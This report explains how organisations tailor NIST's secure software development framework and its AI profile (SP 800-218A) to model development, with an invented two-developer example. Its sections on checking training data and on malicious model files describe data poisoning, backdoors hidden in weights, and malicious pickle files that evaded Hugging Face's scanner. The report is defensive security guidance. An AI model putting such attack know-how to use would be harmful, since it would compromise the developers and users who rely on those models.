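# How organisations tailor secure software development frameworks to AI model development

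## The NIST framework and what tailoring means

A secure software development framework is a list of practices that help an organisation keep vulnerabilities out of the software it makes and protect that software from theft and tampering during development. Software teams already follow some method for designing, building and maintaining a product, usually called a software development life cycle. Few of these methods cover security in detail, so a team adds the framework's practices to whichever method it already uses.

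The best-known example is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST wrote it for ordinary software. AI models only partly resemble ordinary software, so developers who want to apply the SSDF to them have to adapt it. This is called tailoring, which means adding, changing, ranking, replacing or omitting items of a framework to fit a use or an organisation.

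Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson (2022), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, give three aims for the practices: fewer vulnerabilities in released software, less harm when an attacker exploits one that slipped through, and removal of root causes so that the same mistake does not come back. They understand vulnerabilities broadly. Coding bugs count, and so do weak configuration settings, wrong assumptions about what to trust, and outdated risk analysis. They write for buyers as well as makers of software, since a shared vocabulary lets a buyer ask a supplier about a particular practice by name. (US federal purchasing went further, with a required attestation that later gave way to agency judgement.)

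### The structure of version 1.1

The framework has 19 practices and 42 tasks, divided into four groups. Each practice is a security aim, and its tasks are actions that serve it.

| Group | Practices | Tasks | Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization (PO) | 5 | 13 | Security requirements, roles and training, tools, criteria for security checks, protected development environments |
| Protect the Software (PS) | 3 | 4 | Access to code, ways for buyers to verify a release, archives and provenance records |
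| Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) | 8 | 16 | Design, third-party components, coding, build tools, code review, testing, default settings |
| Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) | 3 | 9 | Finding flaws after release, fixing them, tracing their causes |

Each task comes with "notional implementation examples", which illustrate how a team might carry it out, and with references to older, more detailed documents. Practice PS.1, for instance, is meant to prevent unauthorised changes to code, whether accidental or deliberate, and to prevent theft of private code. Its only task, PS.1.1, is to store all forms of code so that only authorised people, tools and services have access. The six implementation examples are keeping code in a repository with restricted access, tying every change to an individual account, having developers sign their changes cryptographically, requiring the code's owner to approve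 changes by others, signing the finished executables, and using cryptographic hashes to detect altered files. The fourteen references include NIST's general catalogue of security controls and the payment card industry's standard for secure software.

No example or combination of examples is compulsory. Souppaya and colleagues specify outcomes and leave the tools and techniques to the user, so two companies can both carry out PS.1.1 with largely different tools. The right measures for this task also depend on the product. According to the first example, open-source code may need protection of its integrity and availability, while other code may also need secrecy. The same distinction applies to AI models, depending on whether developers publish their weights or keep them private.

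### From version 1.0 to the draft of 1.2

NIST released the first version as a white paper in April 2020. Executive Order 14028 of May 2021, which dealt partly with software supply chain security, led to a revision. NIST held a workshop, received more than 150 position papers, and published version 1.1 in February 2022. The revision added a practice on protecting development environments (PO.5) and merged PW.3 into PW.4. NIST did not reuse the number PW.3, so the PW group runs to PW.9 but has eight practices.

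A second executive order, 14306, called for another update. NIST published a draft of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) on 17 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The draft adds two practices. PO.6 covers continuous improvement of an organisation's security processes across the whole framework, and one of its three tasks includes reviewing earlier decisions, particularly decisions to mitigate a vulnerability without issuing an update. PS.4 covers reliable updates, and its four tasks include testing each release, rolling it out in stages, and letting customers return to the previous version if something breaks. If NIST adopts the draft as it stands, the framework will have 21 practices and 49 tasks, and any company that has already tailored version 1.1 will have seven more tasks to decide about.

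NIST planned to issue the final text by 31 March 2026 but seems to have missed that date. Its project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still defined the framework by version 1.1 after an update on 13 April 2026, and the draft was still the latest item in NIST's project news that month. Anyone about to write a profile should first check the current status on NIST's site.

### A starting point, and the grounds for departing from it

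Souppaya and colleagues describe the practices, tasks and examples as a starting point, not "a checklist to follow". They expect users to customise them and list them in no order of priority. Any frequency in the text is a suggestion. They leave terms such as "sensitive data", "qualified person" and "well-secured" undefined because each organisation should define them for its own environment.

Under the NIST framework, organisations should consider risk, cost, feasibility and applicability when deciding which practices to use and how much time and money to give each. They should also consider whether a team can automate a practice, especially at scale. In the framework, some advanced practices depend on simpler ones, so a company that drops a foundational practice may weaken others that it kept.

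Despite this freedom, the NIST framework calls for all producers to follow every practice that applies to them, and expects them to differ mostly in how thoroughly and formally they do so. It gives the example of a team whose software involves no compiler, which does not need the practice on configuring one. But that practice, PW.6, also covers interpreters and build tools, and most teams without a compiler will have one of those, so few can omit it.

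Decisions to omit a practice because of cost or feasibility are harder to police than decisions to omit one because it does not apply. Leaving out a practice that has nothing to apply to adds no risk, but if a company leaves out an applicable practice because it is too expensive, the risk remains and someone has to accept it. The SSDF has no form for recording which of its practices an organisation left out or why. Its closest equivalent covers exceptions to a product's own security requirements. PW.1 calls for a justification wherever a team relaxes or waives a requirement, and the examples under PW.1.2 have the team record the reasons for each approved exception, keep that record for audits, and review the exceptions periodically. An organisation could treat omitted practices the same way, but the SSDF does not require it.

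Responsibility can also fall on more than one company. When a producer builds on another company's cloud platform, Souppaya and colleagues recommend an agreement that assigns each practice and task to one party and specifies how the provider will attest that it has done its share. Many model developers train on rented computers, and many software companies build on models they did not make, so in AI a task is at least as likely to be missed between two companies as within one.

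### Ways to tailor, and three terms

An organisation can alter a framework in six ways. The examples below come from ordinary software, and apart from the compiler they are invented.

- It can add an item. A maker of payment terminals adds a task for wiping cryptographic keys from devices that customers send back.
- It can change an item. A games studio widens PS.1.1 from code to artwork and unreleased story files, because those are what leakers want.
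- It can rank items. A start-up of three people puts multi-factor authentication on its build server this month and leaves formal training plans until next year.
- It can set a parameter, which means filling in a value that the framework leaves open or only suggests. One SSDF example has teams review their security requirements at least once a year; a bank makes it every quarter.
- It can replace an item. A company has inherited a program without its source code, so nobody can review the code. It isolates the program on the network and tests the executable more heavily. This is a compensating measure, a different safeguard with the same aim.
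- It can omit an item, as with the compiler.

These kinds of tailoring overlap in practice. A company that ranks a task last and never gets to it has omitted it without saying so. Replacement needs more justification than the others because the company has to show that the substitute serves the aim of the original. For example, isolating an old program limits what an attacker can reach through it, but does not find the flaws that a code review would have found.

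A baseline is either the set of practices from which tailoring starts or, where a rule requires it, the minimum set that tailoring must keep. The SSDF on its own is a baseline only in the first sense.

A profile is a version of the framework adapted to a use or an organisation. NIST defines a community profile as a baseline of SSDF practices and tasks with enhancements for a particular use case, such as further recommendations, notes, examples or references. Users read it alongside the SSDF. NIST's profile for AI model development is a community profile, and as of April 2026 NIST knew of none by anyone else. An organisational profile is one organisation's selection of practices and tasks, with its priorities and reasons. It will usually remove parts of the SSDF as well as add to it, whereas a community profile, as NIST defines it, only adds. NIST's page describes a method that leads to an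 organisational profile, in which the organisation compares what it achieves now with the outcomes in the SSDF, lists the gaps, and plans to close them in an order that suits its mission and risk tolerance.

An overlay is a published set of changes that adapts a catalogue of security controls to one kind of system or use. Controls are safeguards for information systems in general, such as access rules or logging, so an overlay can cover much more than how a producer develops software.

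### How developers make a model, and where the framework stops fitting

To build an AI model such as a large language model, the developer first collects and filters text, images or program code, often from the public web. Engineers write training code, an ordinary program that defines the model's structure and controls how it learns. The model starts as a very large collection of numbers, called weights, with mostly random values. The training code passes a batch of data through the model, measures how far the model's predictions (of the next word, for example) are from the real data, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, which for a large model takes thousands of processors and weeks or months. The result is a file of weights, which another program loads to compute answers.

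Next, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset so that it follows instructions, refuses certain requests or does one job well. The developer then evaluates the model with standard tests and with people who try to make it misbehave, and may return to earlier steps depending on the results.

Much of the SSDF applies to AI model development unchanged. Its tasks for code also cover training code, and the machines that run that code need restricted access, logs and separation from other networks, as any build server does. Problems arise where a task refers to code but the thing at risk is something else.

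Weights are the clearest case. PS.1.1 covers source code, executable code and configuration in the form of code, and a file of weights is not obviously any of these. A company that read the task literally could protect its scripts but overlook its most valuable file, which gives anyone who copies it most of the product. Widening the task, as the games studio did, solves that problem but not the one with PW.7, the practice on reviewing human-readable code. Souppaya and colleagues let each organisation decide what it deems human-readable, with similar latitude for "executable" in PW.8, the practice on testing, but people still cannot read billions of numbers as they would code. Researchers can trace some of a model's internal features, which is still far from reading it line by line. The weights can therefore contain a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger,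 with no line of code for a reviewer to catch. Organisations have to rely more on testing, which covers only a sample of the inputs a model will meet.

The framework also needs to treat data differently for models. Ordinary software mostly processes data, and one of the examples under PW.1.1 has the team classify data on that basis. Training data shapes a model's behaviour, so an attacker who plants documents in the training set may change what the model does without altering any code or breaking into anything. PS.3.2 calls for provenance data on every component of a release. A developer has to decide whether a training set counts as a component, because excluding it would leave the main influence on the product out of the record.

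Flaws in a model also take longer to fix than flaws in ordinary code. A programmer who finds a faulty function can usually rewrite it and ship a patch, but a model may have no single faulty part to rewrite. The developer can put a filter around the model, a compensating measure that leaves the flaw in place. It can fine-tune the model again, but this may disturb behaviour that was fine before, so it needs to repeat the evaluations. Or it can retrain the model, from an earlier saved state or from the beginning, and pay for the computing time again. If the developer has already published the weights, it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

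Finally, a trained model is hard to rebuild exactly. The SSDF's examples include reproducible builds, where the same source always yields the same program. Under PW.4.1, they also include having a buyer check the source code and build the program itself if it cannot confirm where the finished version came from. With a model, even the developer may not get the same file twice. The starting values and the order of the data are random unless the developer fixes them, and processors working in parallel may add up numbers in a different order each time, which causes small rounding differences that grow over a long run. A buyer normally has neither the data nor the computers to try. A digital signature, of the kind PS.2 recommends, can prove that a file of weights is the one the developer released, but the buyer cannot use it to check which data and code went into the file.

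## NIST's own profile for AI model development

NIST's own adaptation of the SSDF for AI models remains the main published one. In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A), Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) took the practices and tasks of SSDF version 1.1, gave each task a priority, and added advice on training data, weights and trained models. SP 800-218A does not repeat the SSDF's implementation examples, so a team needs both documents.

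### Origin, readers and scope

NIST wrote the profile in response to Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and "dual-use foundation models". NIST held an online workshop on 17 January 2024, published a draft on 29 April, took comments until 2 June, and issued the final text on 26 July.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but NIST kept the profile and still listed it as final in May 2026. In January 2025 NIST's website still described the profile as supporting the order, but NIST had removed that description by April 2026. Companies had never been obliged to follow the profile, so the revocation did not change their duties.

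The profile's glossary keeps the order's definitions. Generative AI covers any model that produces synthetic text, images, video or other content. Dual-use foundation models are a narrower category with at least tens of billions of parameters. They are trained on broad data and perform well (or would after easy modification) at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evading human control. A model still meets this definition if it has safeguards against misuse. The profile therefore applies both to a start-up with a small image generator and to a company whose model could help someone attack a power grid, though the start-up has less reason to protect its model's weights.

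Booth and colleagues write for model producers, who make the models; system producers, who build software on them; and acquirers, who buy or use that software. Model producers have the most to do. The other two groups can use the profile's vocabulary to ask about a supplier's security or to draw up an agreement on which company does which task, much as the SSDF recommends for cloud providers.

The profile covers finding data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating models, and building the finished model into other software. It excludes deployment, operation and most data governance, though it does cover the cybersecurity of data used in development. It deals only with cybersecurity, and Booth and colleagues refer readers to other NIST documents for privacy, intellectual property and bias.

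The profile's table goes beyond these limits in places. Under PW.3.1, a team checks its data for bias and homogeneity as well as for tampering. Under RV.1.1, it logs and analyses all inputs and outputs of its models, which seems to be part of operating them. A developer that follows the scope statement could therefore drop the logging, even though the table includes it. It is safer to settle this explicitly, because otherwise two teams may each assume that the other does the logging.

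### What changed from version 1.1

The profile has 48 tasks, compared with 42 in the SSDF. The six new ones are PO.5.3 on monitoring development environments, PS.1.2 and PS.1.3 on protecting data and weights, and PW.3.1 to PW.3.3 on the integrity of data. The last three belong to a new practice, PW.3, whose number was unused in SSDF version 1.1.

| Group | Tasks | New | High | Medium | Low | No AI-specific addition |
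|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization (PO) | 14 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Protect the Software (PS) | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) | 19 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) | 9 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 48 | 6 | 21 | 22 | 5 | 10 |

The profile rewords three tasks from SSDF version 1.1. In PO.1.3, on requirements for suppliers, it changes "reuse" of a component to "use". PS.3.2, on provenance records, now also mentions SLSA, a scheme for grading how well a producer protects its build process. A one-word change makes PW.2.1 stricter. Version 1.1 calls for an independent person "and/or" an automated process to review a software design, while the profile calls for both. A community profile is supposed only to add to the SSDF, but these edits slightly change the original tasks, and a company that copies its old SSDF answers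 into an AI profile could miss that both kinds of review are now expected.

The AI-specific advice comes as 86 short items of three types: 59 recommendations (R), which are things an organisation should do; 16 considerations (C), which are things it should consider doing; and 11 notes (N), which give information. Each has an identifier, so PS.1.1.C1 is the first consideration under task PS.1.1. Thirty tasks have at least one recommendation, eight have only considerations or notes, and ten have no items. For those ten, which include the three tasks on learning from past vulnerabilities, teams use the SSDF itself.

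Even the recommendations are optional. Booth and colleagues expect organisations to "adapt, customize, and omit items as necessary" according to risk, and they list the same factors as the SSDF, adding that cost models may need updating for AI. In practice, a company that drops a recommendation (R) should probably be able to explain why, whereas for a consideration (C) it probably only needs to have thought about the matter.

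The profile goes beyond the SSDF on record-keeping in one respect. Booth and colleagues accept that a developer can track versions of its source code far better than it can track everything that went into the weights. They want developers to apply secure practices in full where possible, get as close as they can elsewhere, and document the parts of the model that the practices do not cover. They do not provide a format for this documentation.

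### Protecting the weights

The profile keeps the original wording of PS.1.1 but adds a recommendation that secure storage include models, weights, pipelines and reward models. A reward model scores the main model's answers during fine-tuning, and training pushes the main model towards higher scores. The profile also recommends storing reward models separately from the main model and the data. Booth and colleagues do not explain why, but one likely reason is that an intruder who altered the reward model could change what the main model learns without touching its weights.

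Under other items in PS.1.1, each person and program should have no more access than their work requires, and access to weights should only be indirect. For example, a researcher might send prompts to a model through an interface, or submit a training job to the cluster, without being able to open or copy the weights file. A stricter option, listed as a consideration, is to prevent all human access to weights.

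The new task PS.1.3 is about the weights themselves. Developers should keep them apart from training data, restrict access, monitor them continuously, and add further measures in proportion to the risk. The examples range from cheap to very expensive:

- encryption, so that a stolen file is useless without the key
- cryptographic hashes and digital signatures, which reveal changes
- multi-party authorisation, where one person alone cannot approve an action
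- air-gapped environments, which have no connection to other networks

The phrase "in proportion to the risk" leaves most of the decision about protection to the developer. The profile doesn't define levels of attacker or a scale linking a model's abilities to the protection it needs. A start-up can reasonably stop at encryption and hashes. A company that expects foreign intelligence services to target its weights will find the right measures on the list, but no guidance on how many of them are enough.

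Booth and colleagues have already done some of the tailoring. Under PS.1.3, developers monitor the integrity of all weights but monitor confidentiality "for closed models only". This makes sense because published weights are no longer secret, but people who download them still need to know that the file is genuine. PS.1.2 similarly limits confidentiality monitoring to data that is not public.

The recommendation on indirect access has no such condition, but it cannot apply to weights that anyone may download, so an open-weight developer can follow it only before release. Such a developer should probably treat the model as closed until release day for every task under PS.1. An early theft would take away the developer's control over when the model is released, and perhaps over whether it is released at all if final testing reveals something dangerous.

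### Checking training data

Under PW.3.1 (High), developers analyse training, testing and fine-tuning data for signs of poisoning (planted documents), bias, homogeneity and tampering before they use it. The recommendations are to verify the data's integrity, and its provenance when known, and to choose suitable methods for analysing and altering it, such as filtering, anomaly detection and fact-checking. One consideration is to have people look at the data too, though at the scale of a large language model they can only look at samples.

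PW.3.2 (Medium) is the more interesting task for tailoring because it allows for data of unknown origin. Developers track where data came from when they know it, and document which data have no known provenance. Booth and colleagues note that verification is sometimes impossible, but that it still helps to know where the gaps are. For text from the public web, a developer can usually record the address and collection date, but often cannot tell who wrote a page or whether someone edited it shortly before it was collected.

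PW.3.2 is realistic, but it doesn't limit the use of data of unknown provenance. A developer could complete the task by documenting that 90% of its data has no known provenance. An organisation that wants a limit has to set its own. For instance, it could allow data of unknown provenance in pre-training but not in fine-tuning, where a small dataset has a large influence on the model's behaviour.

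The third task, PW.3.3 (Medium), is to include adversarial samples in training and testing data. These are inputs designed to make a model fail, and training on them may help a model resist similar attacks. They are also hazardous to keep, so the task's only recommendation is to test the samples and control how teams use them.

Two tasks elsewhere in the profile support this practice. PS.1.2 (High) protects data against unauthorised access and changes after the check, which would otherwise soon lose its value. According to a note under RV.3.1, reviewing old training data can help a team find the cause of a flaw, so a company that deletes the data loses part of its ability to investigate. But the profile lists keeping the data only as a consideration, "if feasible", and privacy or copyright duties may weigh against keeping it.

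### Separate and monitored environments

PO.5 covers the computers used to develop, train, build, test and distribute a model. Its first task, PO.5.1 (High), has the longest list of additions in the profile, with six recommendations and one consideration. Developers should keep sensitive data in approved places and limit how much computing each user can consume. Training pipelines and the model registry (the store of successive model versions) should be open only to those who need them. Developers should also monitor training activity and registry changes, configure each environment securely, and watch for passwords and keys left in plain text.

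The task is to "separate and protect each environment", but separating the environments from each other "to the extent feasible" is only a consideration. The aim is therefore firm, and the consideration concerns how far to separate them and by what means. A large training run leaves limited room for separation because thousands of processors have to exchange data at high speed. A developer may find it easier to put a strong boundary around the whole cluster than to divide it internally.

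The new task PO.5.3 (High) is continuous monitoring of how software behaves in these environments. The monitoring should include every component that hosts a model or related resources, and the tools should raise an alert when activity passes a risk threshold that the organisation sets. If a company's researchers copy weights between servers all day, security staff who get an alert for every copy will learn to ignore alerts, so the company would do better to restrict copying first.

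PO.5.2, on securing developers' own machines, has only Medium priority and no AI-specific additions. That seems low for a company whose researchers can reach the weights from their laptops, because an attacker who takes over a laptop gets its owner's access. The laptop matters less if the company follows the recommendation on indirect access, so a company should set the priorities for these two items together.

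### Testing, and what to do with a flawed model

Both tasks under PW.8, the practice on testing, have High priority. Booth and colleagues recommend including models in the organisation's testing policy and list types of test such as penetration testing, red teaming (in which testers act as attackers) and adversarial testing. They recommend that the organisation test all its models and retest them when it retrains them or adds data sources. They also suggest, as a consideration, automating tests so that they run again after each change.

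The profile recommends retesting, but a developer that fine-tunes a model every few days cannot repeat every test each time. Automated tests can run overnight, while a red team may need weeks. The developer therefore has to decide which changes require which tests. The profile gives no thresholds for this decision and no criteria for passing.

RV.2.2 (High) covers how an organisation responds to a flaw once it is found. The response should take into account the time and expense of rebuilding a model. The organisation should have criteria and processes for deciding when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version. It should also consider being ready to stop using a model at any time and to continue its work by other means.

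Rolling back is quick, but the earlier version may share the flaw, particularly if the cause is in data both versions were trained on. It may also lack later fixes. Criteria for when to roll back are therefore more useful than an instruction to do so. They are most useful to a developer that runs the model on its own servers and can switch versions for everyone at once. An open-weight developer can only take down the download page and warn its users.

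The draft of SSDF version 1.2 includes a practice on reliable updates (PS.4) that covers some of the same topics. But the AI profile still builds on version 1.1, so if NIST adopts the draft's new tasks, they will have no assigned priority and no AI-specific items until someone updates the profile.

### The default priorities and malicious model files

A task rated High is critically important for AI model development compared with other tasks. A Medium task directly supports the security of that development, and a Low task is useful for secure software but generally no more important than most. Booth and colleagues offer these ratings as a starting point for an organisation's own priorities and do not explain how they chose each one. Because 43 of the 48 tasks are rated High or Medium, the ratings are of limited help to a small team that can only do ten tasks this year.

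PW.6.1, the task on using compilers, interpreters and build tools that improve security, has Low priority. It is a good test of the ranking because it includes, as a consideration, the advice to use secure formats for saving models.

To save a model, a program converts the structures in its memory into a file, which another program later uses to rebuild them. Python, the language of most AI development, has a built-in format for this called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects, and these can call any Python function. Loading a model from a malicious pickle file can therefore run an attacker's code. According to *SafePickle* (2026), people have known about this danger since at least 2011, yet the format is still very common, partly because PyTorch and Scikit-Learn, two popular machine learning libraries, use it. Hugging Face, which runs a very large public site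 for sharing models, created a safer format called Safetensors, which stores only the numbers.

Researchers have found pickle files on Hugging Face that steal passwords, collect information about the victim's computer, or let an attacker control it remotely. Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 that the rate of malicious models uploaded to the site had grown fivefold in a year. That figure does not measure the share of all uploads that are malicious. But even a rare malicious file can spread widely, because a popular model can reach millions of downloads and a program can fetch one with a single line of code.

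On this evidence, a consideration under a Low task looks too weak, but two High tasks also defend against the same attack. PW.4.4 recommends verifying the integrity and provenance of any acquired model, and scanning and testing it for malicious content before use. PW.7.2 recommends scanning all models for malware and backdoors. A company that started with the High tasks would therefore scan every model it downloaded, whatever it did about file formats. The company could also raise the priority of PW.6.1, since the profile's priorities are only a starting point.

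Scanners miss some attacks, which weakens this reply. ReversingLabs, a security company that sells scanning products, found malicious models on Hugging Face in broken pickle files that the site's scanner, Picklescan, could not process properly. When a program loaded such a file, the malicious code at the beginning ran before the program reached the broken part. Picklescan also relies on a list of dangerous functions, and researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, found functions missing from it. *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (2025) lists the site's two safeguards as a pickle scanner and an antivirus program, neither of which detects attacks hidden in the weights.

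A safe format prevents attacks through pickle, so the scanner no longer has to detect every such attack, but other attacks remain possible. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found libraries that run code from a model's metadata, the descriptive information that accompanies the weights. As of December 2025 it had seen no attacks that used this flaw. Changing the format would also not remove a backdoor in the weights.

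There are good reasons to leave safe formats as a consideration. Safetensors does not save a model's architecture or the state of a training run, so a developer that wants to pause and later resume training needs another way to store them. A company that loads only files it made also runs less risk. NIST assigns priorities to whole tasks rather than individual items, so its advice on formats shares a rating with its advice on compiler settings, which matter less for a model than for a web browser.

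For a company that downloads other people's models, though, the Low rating is hard to defend. Such a company would do well to require safe formats for the models it acquires, with exceptions case by case. It should also check the software that loads them. HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory* of 26 February 2026 concerns Flair, a library that loads language models through PyTorch with the safer setting switched off, so PyTorch falls back on pickle. A developer that publishes models should choose a safe format to protect its users, even if its own risk is small.

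The archive task, PS.3.1, is another Low task that may deserve a higher priority. It covers keeping each release's files and supporting data, along with documentation of the whole training process. A developer cannot return to an earlier version under RV.2.2, a High task, unless it kept that version and its components. A developer that leaves the Low tasks until last may therefore have no earlier version to restore during an incident.

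### From the draft to the final text

NIST's changes to the profile between April and July 2024 show which parts people argued over. OpenPolicy (2024), a company that helps technology firms take part in policymaking, reprinted most of the April draft's table in its comments, so that part can be compared with the July version.

| Task | Draft, April 2024 | Final text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| PS.1.2 | Monitor confidentiality and integrity of data | Monitor confidentiality only for non-public data |
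| PW.2.1 | Independent person and/or automated process reviews the design | Both review it |
| PW.3.2 | Track the provenance of all data | Track it when known, and document where it is unknown |
| PW.4.4 | Scan and test acquired models for vulnerabilities | Scan and test for malicious content as well |
| PW.6.1 | No AI-specific item | Consider secure formats for saving models |
| PW.8.2 | Test all models | Also retest after retraining or when adding data sources |
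| RV.2.2 | Be prepared to roll back to a previous model | Set criteria for stopping use and for rolling back |

In the final version, NIST also added about twenty items, five of them recommendations under PO.5.1. The recommendation to allow only indirect access to weights is also new. Overall, the final text is more demanding than the draft, but more lenient about data. NIST added safe file formats only at this late stage, which may be one reason they fall under a task whose priority was set without considering them.

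NIST received comments from at least 25 organisations and individuals, including OpenAI, Google, IBM and HiddenLayer. BSA (2024), a trade association of software companies, asked NIST to keep the flexible, risk-based approach but revise its advice on data provenance and on reverting to previous models. NIST revised both. BSA also asked NIST to acknowledge that companies in different roles would handle reports of security problems differently, and the final text has a new note explaining that "users" in this context means system producers and acquirers. BSA's comments may not have led to these changes, since others may have made the same requests.

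A contributor to *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed that developers document why they selected a model and its hyperparameters (settings they choose before training). The final PS.3.1 includes the part about model selection, but again there is no evidence of a direct link.

Other requests had less effect. In *Comments of the Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group*, M3AAWG, an industry association against online abuse, proposed organising the document around an AI development life cycle. NIST kept the general software life cycle and encouraged organisations to adapt it to whatever machine learning process they use. M3AAWG also expected most organisations to get their AI from others and asked for more on supply chains and AI coding tools. On coding tools, NIST says teams should check all source code for flaws,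 whether a person or an AI wrote it. OpenPolicy wanted references to automation and continuous updating in dozens of places, including continuous audits of models, but NIST kept the audits periodic.

The final profile encouraged two technology industry groups, according to Friedman (2024) in *BSA Senior Director of Policy Henry Young Comments on NIST Generative AI*, but the argument about provenance continued. In its January 2026 *Business Software Alliance Response to the Initial Public Draft*, BSA objected to the word "share" in PS.3.2 of the SSDF 1.2 draft, a task that has producers collect, maintain and share provenance data. BSA said readers could misinterpret the word. The same task in the AI profile also uses it, so a developer that does not intend to publish its provenance records should specify whom it will share them with and on what terms.

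### No community profiles by others

NIST has invited other organisations to publish community profiles and offers to list them on its website, but it had none to list in April 2026. No third-party profile or later NIST statement has been found, so this seems unchanged as of October 2026. An industry group could still have published a profile without telling NIST.

P-SSCRM's *SSDF-AI NIST Secure Software Development Practices for Gen AI version 1.1* maps the tasks in NIST's AI profile to those of P-SSCRM, a framework for managing risk in software supply chains. For example, it links all three data integrity tasks under PW.3 to security terms in contracts. The mapping helps a company that already uses P-SSCRM see which tasks it has covered, but it is not a profile because it does not change, rank or add to the tasks. NIST's control overlay for AI developers is not an SSDF profile either.

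The lack of public profiles is weak evidence about how much companies tailor the SSDF. They may well adapt it privately, because a list of omitted practices would help an attacker. But without public profiles, a hospital software maker or a small open-weight developer has no profile for its own situation to copy and has to work from NIST's general one.

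## A worked example: two developers write their own profiles

Alder Valley and Corvane are invented, as are all the figures about them. Alder Valley is a group of five American hospitals that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own clinical notes. Corvane trains a large closed model and sells access to it. Both want to follow SP 800-218A, NIST's profile for AI model development, and each must turn it into its own organisational profile.

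### What each developer has to protect

Alder Valley's four machine learning engineers downloaded a model with 8 billion weights and fine-tuned it on 400,000 notes to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a family doctor what happened to a patient in hospital. A hospital doctor corrects and signs each draft. The profile's scope includes fine-tuning, so Alder Valley is a model producer for whatever it changes in the model and a system producer for the software around it, although the group may think of itself as an AI customer.

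Corvane has 600 employees and rents thousands of processors from a cloud provider. It trains on web text, licensed collections and examples that contractors write for fine-tuning. Customers send prompts through an interface and never receive the weights.

Both developers start with a risk analysis under PW.1.1. Booth and colleagues list seven threats to consider: poisoned training data, malicious content in inputs and outputs, prompts that overload the service, supply chain attacks, unauthorised disclosure of information, theft of weights, and wrongly configured data pipelines. Alder Valley ranks disclosure first because the notes contain diagnoses. The most likely attackers are a criminal group that steals records for ransom and an employee who is curious about a neighbour. Supply chain attacks come second because developers it doesn't know built the base model. Corvane worries most about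 theft of its weights, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and would interest a rival or a foreign intelligence service. Its second concern is poisoning, because anyone can put text on the web.

The base model that Alder Valley downloaded is public, but the fine-tuned version must be kept secret. Language models memorise some of their training text, and someone who holds the weights can send unlimited, unlogged prompts to extract it. Alder Valley removes names, addresses and record numbers from the notes before training, but a note about a rare disease in a small town can still identify a patient. The group therefore considers the fine-tuned weights as confidential as the notes.

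The choice of fine-tuning method can make this easier. Some methods leave the base weights unchanged and store what the model learned in a small extra file called an adapter. Alder Valley's adapter contains everything the model learned from patients and takes up about 100 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the base model. If the engineers later merge the two files to make the model run faster, the merged file is also confidential.

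Some measures are mandatory. SP 800-53B, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is a guide to selecting and tailoring security controls, mainly for US federal systems. In this guide, NIST says that removing controls that pertain to an applicable law, regulation or policy is "inappropriate". If a legal requirement applies only in certain circumstances, an organisation to which it doesn't apply may drop the control. The guide covers controls rather than SSDF tasks, but the same rule makes sense here, because the law may require something that is optional in SP 800-218A.

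The main law for Alder Valley is HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. It requires hospitals to assess the risks to electronic patient data, restrict and log access to it, and notify patients after a breach. The law dates from 1996, and it is unclear how far it covers weights that have memorised pieces of a record. Alder Valley assumes that it covers them. Corvane has privacy duties for personal data in its customers' prompts, confidentiality duties under its contracts, and further obligations if it sells in the EU. Both developers add a column to their profiles that lists any legal duty behind each item. They may change how they carry out an item with a legal duty behind it, as far as the law allows, but they may not omit it.

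### Eight decisions

The two developers work through the profile using the six tailoring activities listed in NIST SP 800-53B. They look for common controls, which are safeguards that someone else already runs for several systems. They apply scoping considerations, such as whether the technology in question is present. They choose compensating controls only after scoping, to avoid selecting substitutes for controls that don't apply. They also set parameters, add controls where the baseline is too weak, and describe each control in enough detail for someone to implement it.

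| Item | Alder Valley | Corvane |
|---|---|---|
| PS.1.1.C1: no human access to weights | Replace: two administrators must act together | Adapt: large models only, with an emergency procedure |
| PS.1.3: protect the weights | Adapt: integrity for the base model, secrecy as well for the fine-tuned one | Keep |
| PS.3.2.R2: track models trained on sensitive data and decide who may have access | Keep | Adapt: models fine-tuned for customers |
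| PO.5.3: continuous monitoring | Adapt: the hospitals' existing security team does it | Keep |
| PW.3.1: analyse data before use | Adapt: look for errors more than for attacks | Keep, with the strictest checks on fine-tuning data |
| PW.3.2: track provenance | Keep, and list the base model's data as unknown | Adapt: add a limit on unknown data |
| PW.3.3: adversarial samples | Omit | Keep |
| PW.4.4: verify acquired components | Keep, and do it first | Adapt: include contractors' work |

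**Human access to weights.** Shutting people out of the weights entirely works only if software does all the copying, loading and restoring of model files. Corvane can afford to build that software. Alder Valley can't, so it encrypts the adapter and splits the key between two administrators. Both approaches aim to stop one dishonest or careless person from taking the file. NIST expects compensating controls to provide "equivalent or comparable protection", and the split key is comparable at best, because two colleagues in a team of four may approve each other's requests out of habit.

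NIST accepts that a control may be inappropriate if it would interfere with an organisation's mission, for example by endangering people. Alder Valley also considered this argument, but the hospital group could not honestly use it, because if the model is down for a day, doctors write the summaries by hand, as they did until last year.

Corvane exempts models with fewer than a billion weights, whose internals its researchers examine every day. The exemption doesn't cover small models trained on a large model's outputs, because they may have some of the large model's abilities. In an emergency, three people acting together can access a large model's weights, and a fourth person reviews their actions the next morning.

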